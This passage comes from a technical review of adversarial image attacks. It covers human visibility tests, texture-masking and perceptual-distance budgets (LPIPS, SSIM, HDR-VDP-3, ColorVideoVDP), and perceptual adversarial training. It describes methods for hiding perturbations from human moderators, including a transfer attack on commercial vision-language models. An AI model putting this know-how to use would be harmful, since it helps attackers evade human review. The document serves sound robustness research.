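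In 2018, Sharif and colleagues argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in an Lp norm (the family that includes L2 and L-infinity) is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because shifting an image sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance, yet if the image is a fine checkerboard of 0.4 and 0.6, the shift changes every value by 51 levels. To show that closeness is not sufficient, they ran online label tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People often gave different labels to an original and an altered image that were within the usual norm limits of each other, so for those images the limits did not preserve even the true class.

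Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, makes a similar point by measuring distances between handwritten digits. A 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in L2, while noise that changes each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 without changing which digit it shows. L0, which counts changed pixels, and L1 have the same problem. L-infinity does better, giving a distance of 0.996 between the 7 and the 9 but only 0.3 for the noise. This supports using L-infinity to keep labels fixed on MNIST, but noise of 0.3 is plainly visible on a black background.

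In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen and colleagues compared the measures with human judgements. No pixel p-norm fitted the judgements, and neither did several alternatives, including the structural similarity index. Replacing L-infinity with another norm is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

One experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) used a different version of the label test, in which people saw photographs containing a small patch of adversarial noise and tried to guess the class that the classifier had assigned. Of these people, 87% did better than chance, and agreement with the classifier was above chance for every image. About half of a group guessing at random would also score above chance, so the 87% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The attack was not designed to hide the patch, and its designers had noticed that the noise sometimes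 resembled a miniature of the target class. The experiment therefore shows that people can find meaning in visible adversarial noise, but it doesn't show whether they can detect hidden noise.

### How the recent tests differ

Three recent studies measured how often people notice perturbations within L-infinity budgets. Their designs differ in ways that affect the results.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online for a single-image test. The images were 224×224-pixel bird photographs, altered to fool one of two classifiers. Before starting, participants saw a clean image beside one altered at 8/255, and another clean image beside one altered at 1/255. Each participant then judged 50 images, with ten photographs each shown clean and altered at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

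Participants saw every photograph five times and could compare each image with their memory of its other versions, which makes this test easier than a true single-image test. Also, 40 of the 50 images were altered. People who notice that most images look slightly wrong may become more willing to answer "altered", which would raise both hits and false alarms.

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. Twenty-six volunteers each judged 30 pairs of images at each of three budgets, for 780 judgements per budget. Each pair consisted of an original and its altered copy, and volunteers said which image was altered or that the two were the same. Because no pair contained identical images, the test provides no false-alarm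 rate. Noise is also hard to hide in faces because skin is smooth.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, studied M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that describe images in words. It is a transfer attack, computed on other networks and meant to make the target model describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. Participants saw 50 images one at a time in random order, 25 altered and 25 clean, and labelled each one. The results are averages over ten groups of users. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the moderator's situation, and it is the only one whose published figures allow d′ to be calculated.

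| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Clean images called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single image, each photograph shown five times | Most flagged | Over 80% flagged | Not tested | Shown only in a graph |
| Xu and colleagues | Side by side, three possible answers | 35% correct | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single image, half of them clean | Not tested | 27.4% flagged | 42% flagged | 6.9% in the 8/255 test, 2% in the 16/255 test |

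### What the numbers mean

At 8/255, the share of altered images that people identified ranges from 27.4% to over 80%. Differences in caution could explain part of this gap. In Zhao and colleagues' test at 16/255, people flagged 42% of altered images but only 2% of clean ones, so they were very reluctant to call an image altered. Their sensitivity (d′) was z(42%) − z(2%), or about 1.85. With a neutral cutoff, they would have flagged about 82% of the altered images and 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255, the corresponding d′ was about 0.88, which gives 67% and 33% at a neutral cutoff.

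By this measure, M-Attack-V2 is well above the threshold of visibility at 16/255 and slightly below it at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the images at 16/255 passed inspection by people who were looking for perturbations. Both descriptions are accurate, but the pass rate depends on how willing people were to raise false alarms. The estimate of d′ is also uncertain because the false-alarm rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 3.6% instead of 2%, which is within the reported spread, d′ would fall to 1.6.

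It is reasonable for moderators to be cautious about flagging images when attacks are rare. If a moderator with these rates checks 10,000 images, ten of them attacked, the moderator catches about four attacks and also flags about 200 clean images. An attack can therefore succeed in practice at a size that people would readily detect in a laboratory.

Redgrave and Czajka report that participants flagged most images at 4/255 and almost always missed the smallest perturbations. The first finding fits the rough estimate from laboratory thresholds that noise of four levels is just visible on a plain grey field. The result is harder to interpret without a d′, which depends on false alarms as well as hits. A hit rate of 80% gives a d′ of about 1.7 with 20% false alarms, but only 0.8 with 50%.

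Xu and colleagues describe the 35% correct answers at 4/255 as statistically identical to chance, since there were three possible answers. That assumes people who saw no difference chose among the three at random. Someone who saw no difference and said so every time would score 0%. The 35% could therefore come from people who saw nothing and guessed, or from people who saw the perturbation in about a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest.

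Xu and colleagues give only the total error rate, without separating the pairs where people picked the wrong image from those where they chose neither. That split would show whether people could see the perturbation at 4/255. If they picked the wrong image as often as the right one, they could not see it. If they picked the right image in 35% of pairs and the wrong one in 5%, they were correct in seven of every eight pairs where they chose an image. Xu and colleagues also report Z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 for the three budgets and take the negative value as confirmation that people could not tell the images apart. These scores are close to the inverse normal transform of the proportion correct, so a negative value only means that fewer than half the answers were correct. The rise from 35% to 88.3% correct shows that visibility increases steeply between 4/255 and 16/255, but the claim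 that 4/255 is invisible on faces remains unproven.

### Equal limits, unequal visibility

Zhao and colleagues ran a second test comparing four attacks with the same L-infinity limit of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 images were altered, but the instructions said that exactly half were and asked participants to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Images picked as altered | Root-mean-square change |
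|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 levels |

Because participants had to pick half the images, the four percentages must average 50%, so they rank the attacks against one another but don't show how visible any of them is. The ranking is still informative because the rates ranged from 30% to 84% under the same L-infinity limit. L2 size matches participants' choices somewhat better, since the two attacks with the larger changes were also the ones people picked most often. But SSA-CWA's changes were larger in L2 than AnyAttack's, although participants picked AnyAttack's images far more often. M-Attack-V2's changes were about a fifth larger than M-Attack's, with no clear difference in visibility. The pattern of a perturbation evidently matters as well as its size, even before accounting for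 texture.

How much visibility limits an attacker depends on the target. Redgrave and Czajka's attacks, which had full access to an ordinary ResNet-50, reduced its accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15% with perturbations of 1/255, which people rarely notice. M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack on commercial models, needs much larger changes. Against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 13% of images at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255, as judged by another language model. Transfer attackers have the most to gain from hiding larger perturbations in texture.

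### An attack based on local entropy

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) tests this idea with a masking map based on entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. For each pixel, the method counts how often each intensity occurs in the surrounding neighbourhood and computes

S = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the neighbourhood's pixels with intensity k. The map S then determines how strongly the attack may alter each pixel. The attack is otherwise the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), an iterated sign attack, and its designers call their version the Entropy-based Iterative Method.

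In a neighbourhood of 16 pixels, the entropy S is 0 if all the values are equal, 1 if half the pixels have one value and the other half have another, and 4 if all 16 values differ. Entropy depends on how many different values there are and how evenly they occur, but not on how far apart they are. A sharp black-and-white edge with equal numbers of pixels on each side therefore scores 1, the same as a barely visible alternation between grey levels 127 and 128.

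Entropy avoids the standard deviation's excessive tolerance for sharp edges, but it can score smooth areas too high. If camera noise or a gentle gradient gives all 16 pixels in a patch of sky slightly different values, the patch scores 4, more than the sharp edge and as much as high-contrast gravel. Grouping similar intensities before counting them would reduce this problem.

The method's designers compared it with ordinary BIM in a user study and reported significant evidence that it conceals perturbations from people. How strongly this supports masking depends on the relative sizes of the two perturbations. If the map is scaled so that its highest value is 1 and both attacks use the same ε, the entropy-based attack cannot change any pixel by more than BIM's limit, and it must change most pixels by less. Its perturbations should then be harder to see simply because they are smaller. To show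 that texture hides the perturbations, the study would have to give the entropy-based attack a larger ε or compare the two attacks at equal success rates.

### The invisible patch

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, report the largest difference in visibility between a texture-based attack and a conventional one. Their attack, the Invisible Adversarial Patch, alters only a square of 84×84 pixels, or 14% of a 224×224 image, and tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. It works as follows:

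1. Choose a position for the square. The attack adds up, over the pixels in each possible square, how much the region matters to the classifier multiplied by a tolerance close to Croce and Hein's sigma-map. It picks the square with the highest total.
2. Start from the original pixels and adjust them to raise the probability of the target class and lower that of the true class. A penalty based on Luo and colleagues' distance discourages changes in smooth places.
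3. At each step, average the gradient over the three colour channels and multiply it by the pixel's current value and its tolerance. This changes a pixel's brightness while approximately preserving its colour.
4. Stop when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

The attack has no fixed limit on how far a pixel may change. Dutta and Zhang argue that targeted patches need large changes, and that these should be placed well rather than capped. They acknowledge that because the method does not compare a pixel's new value with its neighbours', single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark.

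The baseline was PGD confined to a patch, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning each saw 20 pairs of clean and attacked images, ten from each method. For each pair, they answered whether the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. They identified the attacked image in 94.5% of the PGD pairs and 4.2% of the invisible-patch pairs, or about 12 of 280.

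The invisible patch was harder to see than the PGD patch and at least as effective. It succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, compared with 97.8% for the PGD patch. Against a larger transformer, the rates were 99.4% and 70.5%. This is the strongest published evidence that attackers benefit from considering human vision.

The experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from texture. The attack combines a chosen position, a tolerance map, a colour rule and a penalty on visible change, and any of these could account for much of the difference. The test also did not match the two methods in L2 or L-infinity size, so the penalty may have made the perturbation smaller overall. Repeating the human test without the tolerance map would isolate the map's contribution.

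Mixing the two kinds of patch in one session may also have exaggerated the difference between them. After seeing several obvious squares of noise, participants would expect attacked images to look that way and might accept anything subtler as clean. The test had no pairs of identical clean images, so it does not show how often participants would have flagged an unaltered picture. Even so, 4.2% is very low for a side-by-side test with trained viewers, and these flaws are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

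### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies compares a masking-based budget with a norm ball at equal visibility. The attacks in *IAP* have nearly equal success rates on ResNet-50, but its texture-based attack uses a penalty instead of a budget.

A decisive test would run both attacks on the same photographs and against the same classifier, with ε and κ set so that both kinds of perturbation are equally visible, say at d′ = 1. If the masking-based attack then succeeded more often, texture would be helping the attacker.

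Half the images should be clean, and no participant should see the same photograph twice. The photographs should range from mostly smooth to mostly textured, because an overall average could hide that the advantage is large on foliage and absent on faces. Participants should view the images at a fixed distance and magnification, and only some groups should see the original alongside.

The test also needs a control for location. One option is to cut the finished masking-based perturbation into small blocks and move them from textured to smooth areas, keeping their sizes and patterns. If people detect the rearranged version much more often, the texture was hiding the perturbation. If they detect both equally often, the advantage came from the perturbation's size or pattern. The rearranged perturbation would probably no longer fool the classifier, but that doesn't matter for a test of visibility.

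Such an experiment need not be large. With 400 judgements of altered images per condition, a hit rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a ten-point difference would stand out. Reaching this precision would actually take more than 400 judgements per condition, because answers from the same person or about the same photograph are not independent. Xu and colleagues collected 780 judgements per budget from only 26 volunteers. Making the masking-based attack as strong as its budget permits is harder than collecting enough judgements.

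## Computed and learned perceptual distances as budgets

A masking map fixes a limit for each pixel before the attack begins. Another approach lets the attacker change any pixels by any amount, as long as a perceptual distance between the clean image x and the altered image x′ stays below a threshold:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

A perceptual distance takes both whole images as input, so it can respond to the pattern of a change as well as its size. *HDR-VDP-3* (Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji, 2023) distinguishes quality metrics, which rate how badly a distortion spoils a picture, from visibility metrics, which predict whether people will notice it. A budget for hidden attacks should use a visibility metric, but the popular distances don't quite measure visibility, and the best-known budget of this kind uses a measure of similarity.

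### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images one small patch at a time and averages the results. For a clean patch and its altered copy, the score is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the means of the two patches, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and s is their covariance. The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical patches score 1, so a budget can require that 1 − SSIM stay below ε.

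Suppose an attacker adds fine random noise of variance n² without changing the patch's mean. The score becomes

1 − n² / (2σ² + n² + c₂)

Noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels lowers the SSIM score to 0.79 on a flat patch, but only to 0.99 on a texture with a standard deviation of 30 levels. By this formula, a given SSIM budget should allow far more noise in texture than in flat areas. In the pair of pictures from *Active Image Indexing*, the perturbation shaped by a JND map was larger but had the higher SSIM, which fits this prediction.

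### HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP

A visible-difference predictor simulates the early stages of human vision. HDR-VDP-3 starts from the light the screen emits and models glare inside the eye and the response of the retina. It then splits each image into bands of spatial frequency and orientation, and applies contrast sensitivity and masking to each band. Its side-by-side mode maps the share of people likely to notice a difference at each place in the picture. A budget could require this share to stay below, say, 10% everywhere. A separate mode covers the two images alternating every half second.

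ColorVideoVDP also splits images into frequency bands, and into one light-dark and two colour channels, but it ignores orientation to save computation. Let C be the contrast at one place in one band and channel, multiplied by the eye's sensitivity to that band. A value of 1 then corresponds roughly to the detection threshold on a plain background. The visible difference is

D = |C_altered − C_clean|^p / (1 + M)

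The masking term M takes the smaller of |C_altered| and |C_clean|, raises it to a power q, blurs it over a small neighbourhood and adds up the channels with fitted weights. In a clear sky, M is close to 0 and the difference counts in full. In strong texture, M is large, and if one channel dominates, the threshold grows as the texture's contrast to the power q/p. *ColorVideoVDP* compares six masking models, including one based on Watson and Solomon's, and reports that the model described here worked best.

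Taking the smaller contrast closes two loopholes in the per-pixel maps. First, noise added to a clear sky cannot mask itself, because the clean sky still has almost no contrast. The iterative version of *AdvJND* allowed this because it recomputed its map from the altered image. Second, the sigma-map lets an attacker flatten a fine checkerboard to plain grey. In ColorVideoVDP, the flattened area has no contrast, so M falls to about 0 and the full loss of contrast counts.

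ColorVideoVDP's final score might let a plainly visible patch pass, because the metric takes a root-mean-square average of the differences over all the pixels in a band before it combines the bands. A 16×16 patch covers about 0.5% of a 224×224 image, and the square root of that share is 0.07, so a change confined to the patch counts about 7% as much as the same change across the whole image. A limit on the largest local difference would catch such a patch, but the metric's designers did not train it to predict accurate maps of local visibility. HDR-VDP-3's side-by-side mode is better suited to that.

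### LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), introduced in 2018, passes both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs and compares the network's internal activations. It contains no explicit model of the eye.

Layer l of the network produces a grid of wₗ × hₗ positions with many channels at each. LPIPS first scales the activations at every position to a total length of 1, which gives ĝₗ(x). In the version that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use, it then joins all L layers into one long vector and measures an ordinary L2 distance:

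φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L) )

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for that version without the final square root. Thresholds from different papers are not interchangeable, because even with equal weights a distance of 0.5 with the square root would be 0.25 without it.

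Scaling activations to a fixed length resembles the divisive gain control in models of masking. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 4 at some position, and a perturbation adds 1 to the first. The scaled vector moves by 0.14. If the activations were 30 and 40, the same addition would move it by only 0.016. A given change in activation therefore adds less to the distance where texture already produces strong activations. This may explain why LPIPS behaves as if it had a masking model, although nobody built one into it.

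### A test of 34 metrics

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai et al., 2025) tests 34 metrics in classic vision experiments, with each metric taking the place of a human observer. The metric compares a reference image with a copy that has a small patch of grating added, and the patch's contrast is varied. The reference is a plain field in the detection test and a grating or broadband noise in the masking tests. The alignment score is the correlation between the metric's output and the patch's contrast, expressed in multiples of the human threshold.

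| Metric | Detection on a plain field | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

PSNR is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, so a PSNR budget is an L2 ball in other units. PSNR does not model masking, so its scores of about 0.45 are a useful baseline. LPIPS can use image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG.

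The plots are more informative than the scores. For SSIM and several other metrics, the contrast needed for a given response hardly changed as the masker grew stronger. HDR-VDP-3's thresholds rose steadily with the masker, but masking did not weaken at low contrast as it does in people. MS-SSIM, which repeats the SSIM comparison on progressively smaller copies of the image, and ColorVideoVDP reproduced both the rise and the weakening. LPIPS and DISTS, another metric built on a convolutional network, showed a distinct dip like the one Legge and Foley measured, but at higher contrasts than in people. Most of the other metrics lacked this dip. ColorVideoVDP has no true dip because its M can only raise a threshold.

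SSIM's result is surprising given its formula, though scale may explain part of it. SSIM usually compares patches about 11 pixels wide, less than a fifth of a degree at this test's 60 pixels per degree, and a broad grating looks almost like a plain slope through such a small window. That would also explain why MS-SSIM responded more. Scale does not explain the weak response to noise, which varies at every scale.

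SSIM is therefore an unreliable budget. It may allow more fine noise in fine texture, but it allows little more of the patterns in this test. Unlike the eye, it also responds most strongly to the highest frequencies, so an attacker would benefit from using broad, soft stripes, which people see easily.

HDR-VDP-3's lack of a dip should matter very little, because facilitation occurs only on maskers fainter than almost any visible texture. It scores high in all three tests, so it looks like the best guide to visibility in the table.

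LPIPS handles masking well, but it scored below PSNR on a plain field because its sensitivity peaks at the wrong frequencies. An LPIPS budget should therefore work better on gravel than on sky, where people are most likely to notice a change. ColorVideoVDP is better at detection on plain fields than at masking, although its detection score of 0.89 is partly due to the test and the metric using the same model of contrast sensitivity. MS-SSIM's masking scores are only slightly above PSNR's, so a metric can produce a plot with the right shape without being very accurate.

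All of these tests used artificial patterns, so the ranking might change on natural images. Hammou and colleagues left out the masking maps that Alam and colleagues measured on photographs because those data are harder to interpret.

### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues begin with an ideal budget, the set of all perturbations that people cannot see. If d\* is the true perceptual distance, this set contains every x′ with d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*, where the threshold ε\* may depend on the image. Nobody can compute d\*, so they substitute LPIPS. An adversarial example in their neural perceptual threat model satisfies

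f(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

where f is the classifier and y the true label. The network that defines φ can be a separate one, which makes the attack externally bounded, or the classifier itself, which makes it self-bounded. In a self-bounded attack the budget changes with the classifier, so scores for two classifiers are not strictly comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues use AlexNet as a fixed yardstick when they test defences.

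They propose two attacks, both of which try to raise the score of some wrong class above that of the true class. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) follows the usual pattern of stepping and projecting. Near the current image, a small step δ changes φ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of φ's derivatives. Among all steps with ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η, the one that raises the loss L fastest is

δ\* = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ∇L‖₂

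where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. The allowed steps form an ellipsoid. The weighted L2 budget based on a masking map is the special case in which JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 1/mᵢ², so that each pixel moves in proportion to mᵢ² times its gradient. LPIPS has off-diagonal entries too, so the cost of changing one pixel depends on what happens to its neighbours. For a 224×224 photograph the matrix would have about 23 billion entries, so the attack never writes it out and solves for the step approximately by the conjugate gradient method. The projection back to the LPIPS bound is also approximate.

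The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows linearly outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial example within the bound.

### How well LPIPS tracked visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues ran an online study to check whether LPIPS tracks what people see. It used images from seven attacks, each at three budget sizes. Participants saw one image of a pair for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. At that false-alarm rate, a hit rate of only 23% gives a d′ of about 1 under the simple formula for single images.

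LPIPS based on AlexNet correlated with visibility at 0.94, well above L2, and even a network with random weights did better than L2. But this correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so a distance could rank the seven attacks correctly and still fail to predict which photographs hide a given attack well. Masking mainly concerns these differences between photographs. Testing three budget sizes also raises the correlation, because almost any distance is greater for a large perturbation than for a small one of the same type.

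### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) replaces the norm ball in the min-max training described earlier with an LPIPS bound. It uses a faster version of LPA that follows a fixed schedule for λ and skips the final projection, so some training images fall slightly outside the bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT with a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. They used five attacks that PAT does not train on: an L-infinity attack, an L2 attack, one that changes JPEG frequency coefficients, one that warps the image and one that shifts its colours. They used the observer study to set budgets at which the attacks were similarly visible. The figures are accuracies in percent.

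| Training | Clean | All five | Warping | Recolouring | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 1.6 |

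An image counts in the column for all five attacks only if the network withstands every one. PAT more than doubled the best previous figure in that column, a strong result for a defence trained on none of the five. Almost all of its gain over L2 training comes from warping and recolouring. Against the other three attacks, the L2-trained network did about as well. LPIPS helped with changes that pixel norms measure badly, such as small shifts. The comparison does not show that LPIPS helped with noise hidden in texture, because none of the five attacks was designed to hide its changes there.

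On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet withstood all the unseen attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.4% for the best of three methods that trained on those attacks directly. It also took a quarter of the training time. But its clean accuracy was only 71.6%, and it scored 28.7% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, where ordinary L-infinity training scored 49.0%.

Later researchers adopted these tools. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) includes LPIPS budgets among its tests, with bounds up to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and counts a model as robust only if it withstands both PPGD and LPA. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) at least halved PAT's training time by training on selected subsets of the data, and accuracy on unseen attacks remained competitive.

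### Attacks on the distance

A perceptual distance can score an invisible change as large, so that the budget leaves out a real threat. It can also score a visible change as small, in which case the budget admits an attack that anyone would notice.

The published attacks on LPIPS and similar distances demonstrate the first error. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with two distorted images, one of which is closer to a reference according to both people and the metric. A further change that people cannot see then reverses the metric's ranking. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for perturbations that maximize LPIPS within an L-infinity limit of 0.05. For nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set, the distance rose above 0.5, a value they treat as visible. They call perturbations within the 0.05 limit nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 levels. In Xu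 and colleagues' side-by-side test, people identified most of the altered faces at only 8 levels, so some of the large LPIPS distances may have been correct.

An attacker can also use this method in reverse, starting from a plainly visible pattern and adjusting the pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations return close to their original values. This is plausible because convolutional networks barely respond to many input directions, though these papers do not demonstrate it. LPA will find such directions by itself if they affect the classifier. The observer study by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests that this was not a large problem at the budgets they used, because LPIPS still tracked visibility across all seven attacks, including PPGD and LPA.

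A distance that overstates invisible changes can also lead to a budget that allows obvious ones. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer distance that combines the outputs of three large vision models and learns from human judgements of similarity. The attack produced images that look identical to the original but lie as far from it, by DreamSim's measure, as photographs of something else. A threshold high enough to admit these images would therefore also admit entirely different pictures.

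### R-LPIPS

R-LPIPS keeps the construction of LPIPS but fits its channel weights by adversarial training, with perturbed patches among the examples. For distortions made by neural networks, LPIPS agreed with human choices 83.5% of the time, falling to 70.0% after an attack of 8/255 on one of the patches. R-LPIPS scored 83.0% without the attack and 75.2% with it. For colour distortions under the same attack, R-LPIPS scored slightly lower than LPIPS, at 58.0% compared with 58.7%.

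Ghazanfari and colleagues then rebuilt PPGD and LPA with R-LPIPS as the bound and tested them on the CIFAR-10 networks from Laidlaw and colleagues. This change lowered the accuracy of PAT with AlexNet from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. PAT's protection therefore depends on the exact distance used in training, much as norm-ball defences depend on ε. Both bounds were 0.5, but R-LPIPS tends to give smaller values to the same perturbation, so its 0.5 probably allows larger changes. The results therefore don't show that R-LPIPS attacks are stronger at equal visibility. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible and show examples, but report no test with observers.

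### What LipSim guarantees

LipSim has a proven limit on how much a perturbation can change its perceptual distance. Its network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning that the output never moves further than the input does, and every output vector has length 1. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their outputs. Perturbing either image by δ can therefore change the distance by at most ‖δ‖₂.

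The network cannot use DreamSim's own components, because they lack this property. It learns to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet, and then trains on a set of human judgements about which of two images is closer to a reference. For such a judgement, the certified radius is

R = [ d(x, x_far) − d(x, x_near) ] / ‖f(x_far) − f(x_near)‖₂

and no perturbation of the reference x smaller than R can reverse the choice. If the two distances differ by 0.1 and the outputs for the two images are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. Because all outputs have length 1, the formula can never give a radius above 1. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, an L2 size of 1 is about two-thirds of a grey level per value.

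A budget needs visible changes to score as large, but the guarantee only prevents tiny changes from doing so. A network that gave the same output for every image would satisfy the Lipschitz condition and rate all images as identical. For outputs of length 1, the guarantee also limits the distance between x and x + δ to at most ½‖δ‖₂², so a LipSim budget of 0.5 contains the entire L2 ball of radius 1, whether the perturbation falls on gravel or in the sky.

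### Movement towards another class

A budget can also depend on whether a change brings the image closer to a different class, regardless of whether the change is visible. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues presented such a budget, called projected displacement, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2025.

For an image x, they take 50 representative training images from every other class. Each of these, x̃, defines an unsafe direction u, the unit vector from x towards x̃. The threat of a perturbation δ is

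d_PD(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂)

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ moves the image in direction u. Moving halfway to a training image of another class gives a threat of at least 1, the recommended limit. In the main example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an L-infinity size of 240/255. Gaussian noise scores 0.82, a change in saturation 0.38 and motion blur 1.30, while a change that turns the picture into one of another class scores 3.16. The ranking is sensible, but a limit of 1 would exclude the motion blur even though the fruit is still recognisable.

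Masking describes what an attacker can do without anyone noticing, while projected displacement describes what a classifier ought to withstand whether or not anyone notices. Projected displacement can be low for both grain in the sky and grain on gravel, because neither moves the picture far towards another class. A perturbation that points away from all the other training images scores 0 at any size.

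Muthukumar and colleagues therefore combined their limit with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 when they tested models from RobustBench. The strongest model's accuracy rose from 25% under the L-infinity limit alone to 32% under both limits, and XCiT's rose from 4% to 17%. But the team ran an ordinary attack and then projected the result onto the smaller budget. Shirian and colleagues' clipping experiment showed how much this can weaken an attack, so the true accuracies under both limits are probably lower.

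### Choosing between a distance and a map

| Budget | Work at each attack step | Projection | Shape of the allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking map | One multiplication and one clip per value | Exact and immediate | Box |
| LPIPS | A pass through a second network, unless self-bounded | Approximate and slow | Not convex |
| ColorVideoVDP | Several filters, then masking in every band | No simple formula | No simple description |
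| Projected displacement | Comparison with up to 49,950 directions on ImageNet | Fast if approximate, slower if exact | Convex, with flat sides |

The extra computation matters more in training, where the attack runs on every batch, than in a single evaluation. Laidlaw and colleagues still found PAT nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training, because their training attack avoids projection.

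The shape of the allowed set matters more for proving robustness. Certification methods already exist for boxes with unequal sides and for ellipsoids, but this work includes no comparable method for a classifier under an LPIPS budget. LipSim's certificates cover the distance's judgements, not a classifier's predictions.

Maps are also easier to check. Anyone can read the limit at a given pixel, see that a window blind wrongly gets a limit of zero, and trace the mistake to the formula. An LPIPS score of 0.5 can't be explained this way, and it depends on which network produced it. ColorVideoVDP falls between the two because it has fitted weights, but each stage corresponds to something vision scientists have measured.

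These maps are simple, but they ignore the pattern of a change, whereas a visible-difference predictor can distinguish broad stripes from fine noise of the same amplitude. An attacker could combine the two by searching inside a large box and adding ColorVideoVDP's score to the loss as a penalty, which is possible because the metric is differentiable. The attacker could then use HDR-VDP-3's map to check the finished image for any place where too many people would notice the change.

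## Defences under masking budgets and attacks outside them

Most defences come with a claim of robustness within a norm ball. If that ball contains every change a masking-based budget allows, the defence also covers the masking budget. Otherwise, the designer has to train, certify or at least test against the masking budget directly.

### When a norm-ball guarantee covers a masking budget

A masking box allows any perturbation with |δᵢ| ≤ κmᵢ. An L-infinity guarantee at ε covers the whole box if

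κ · max mᵢ ≤ ε

because no value can then leave the ball. An L2 guarantee of radius R covers it if

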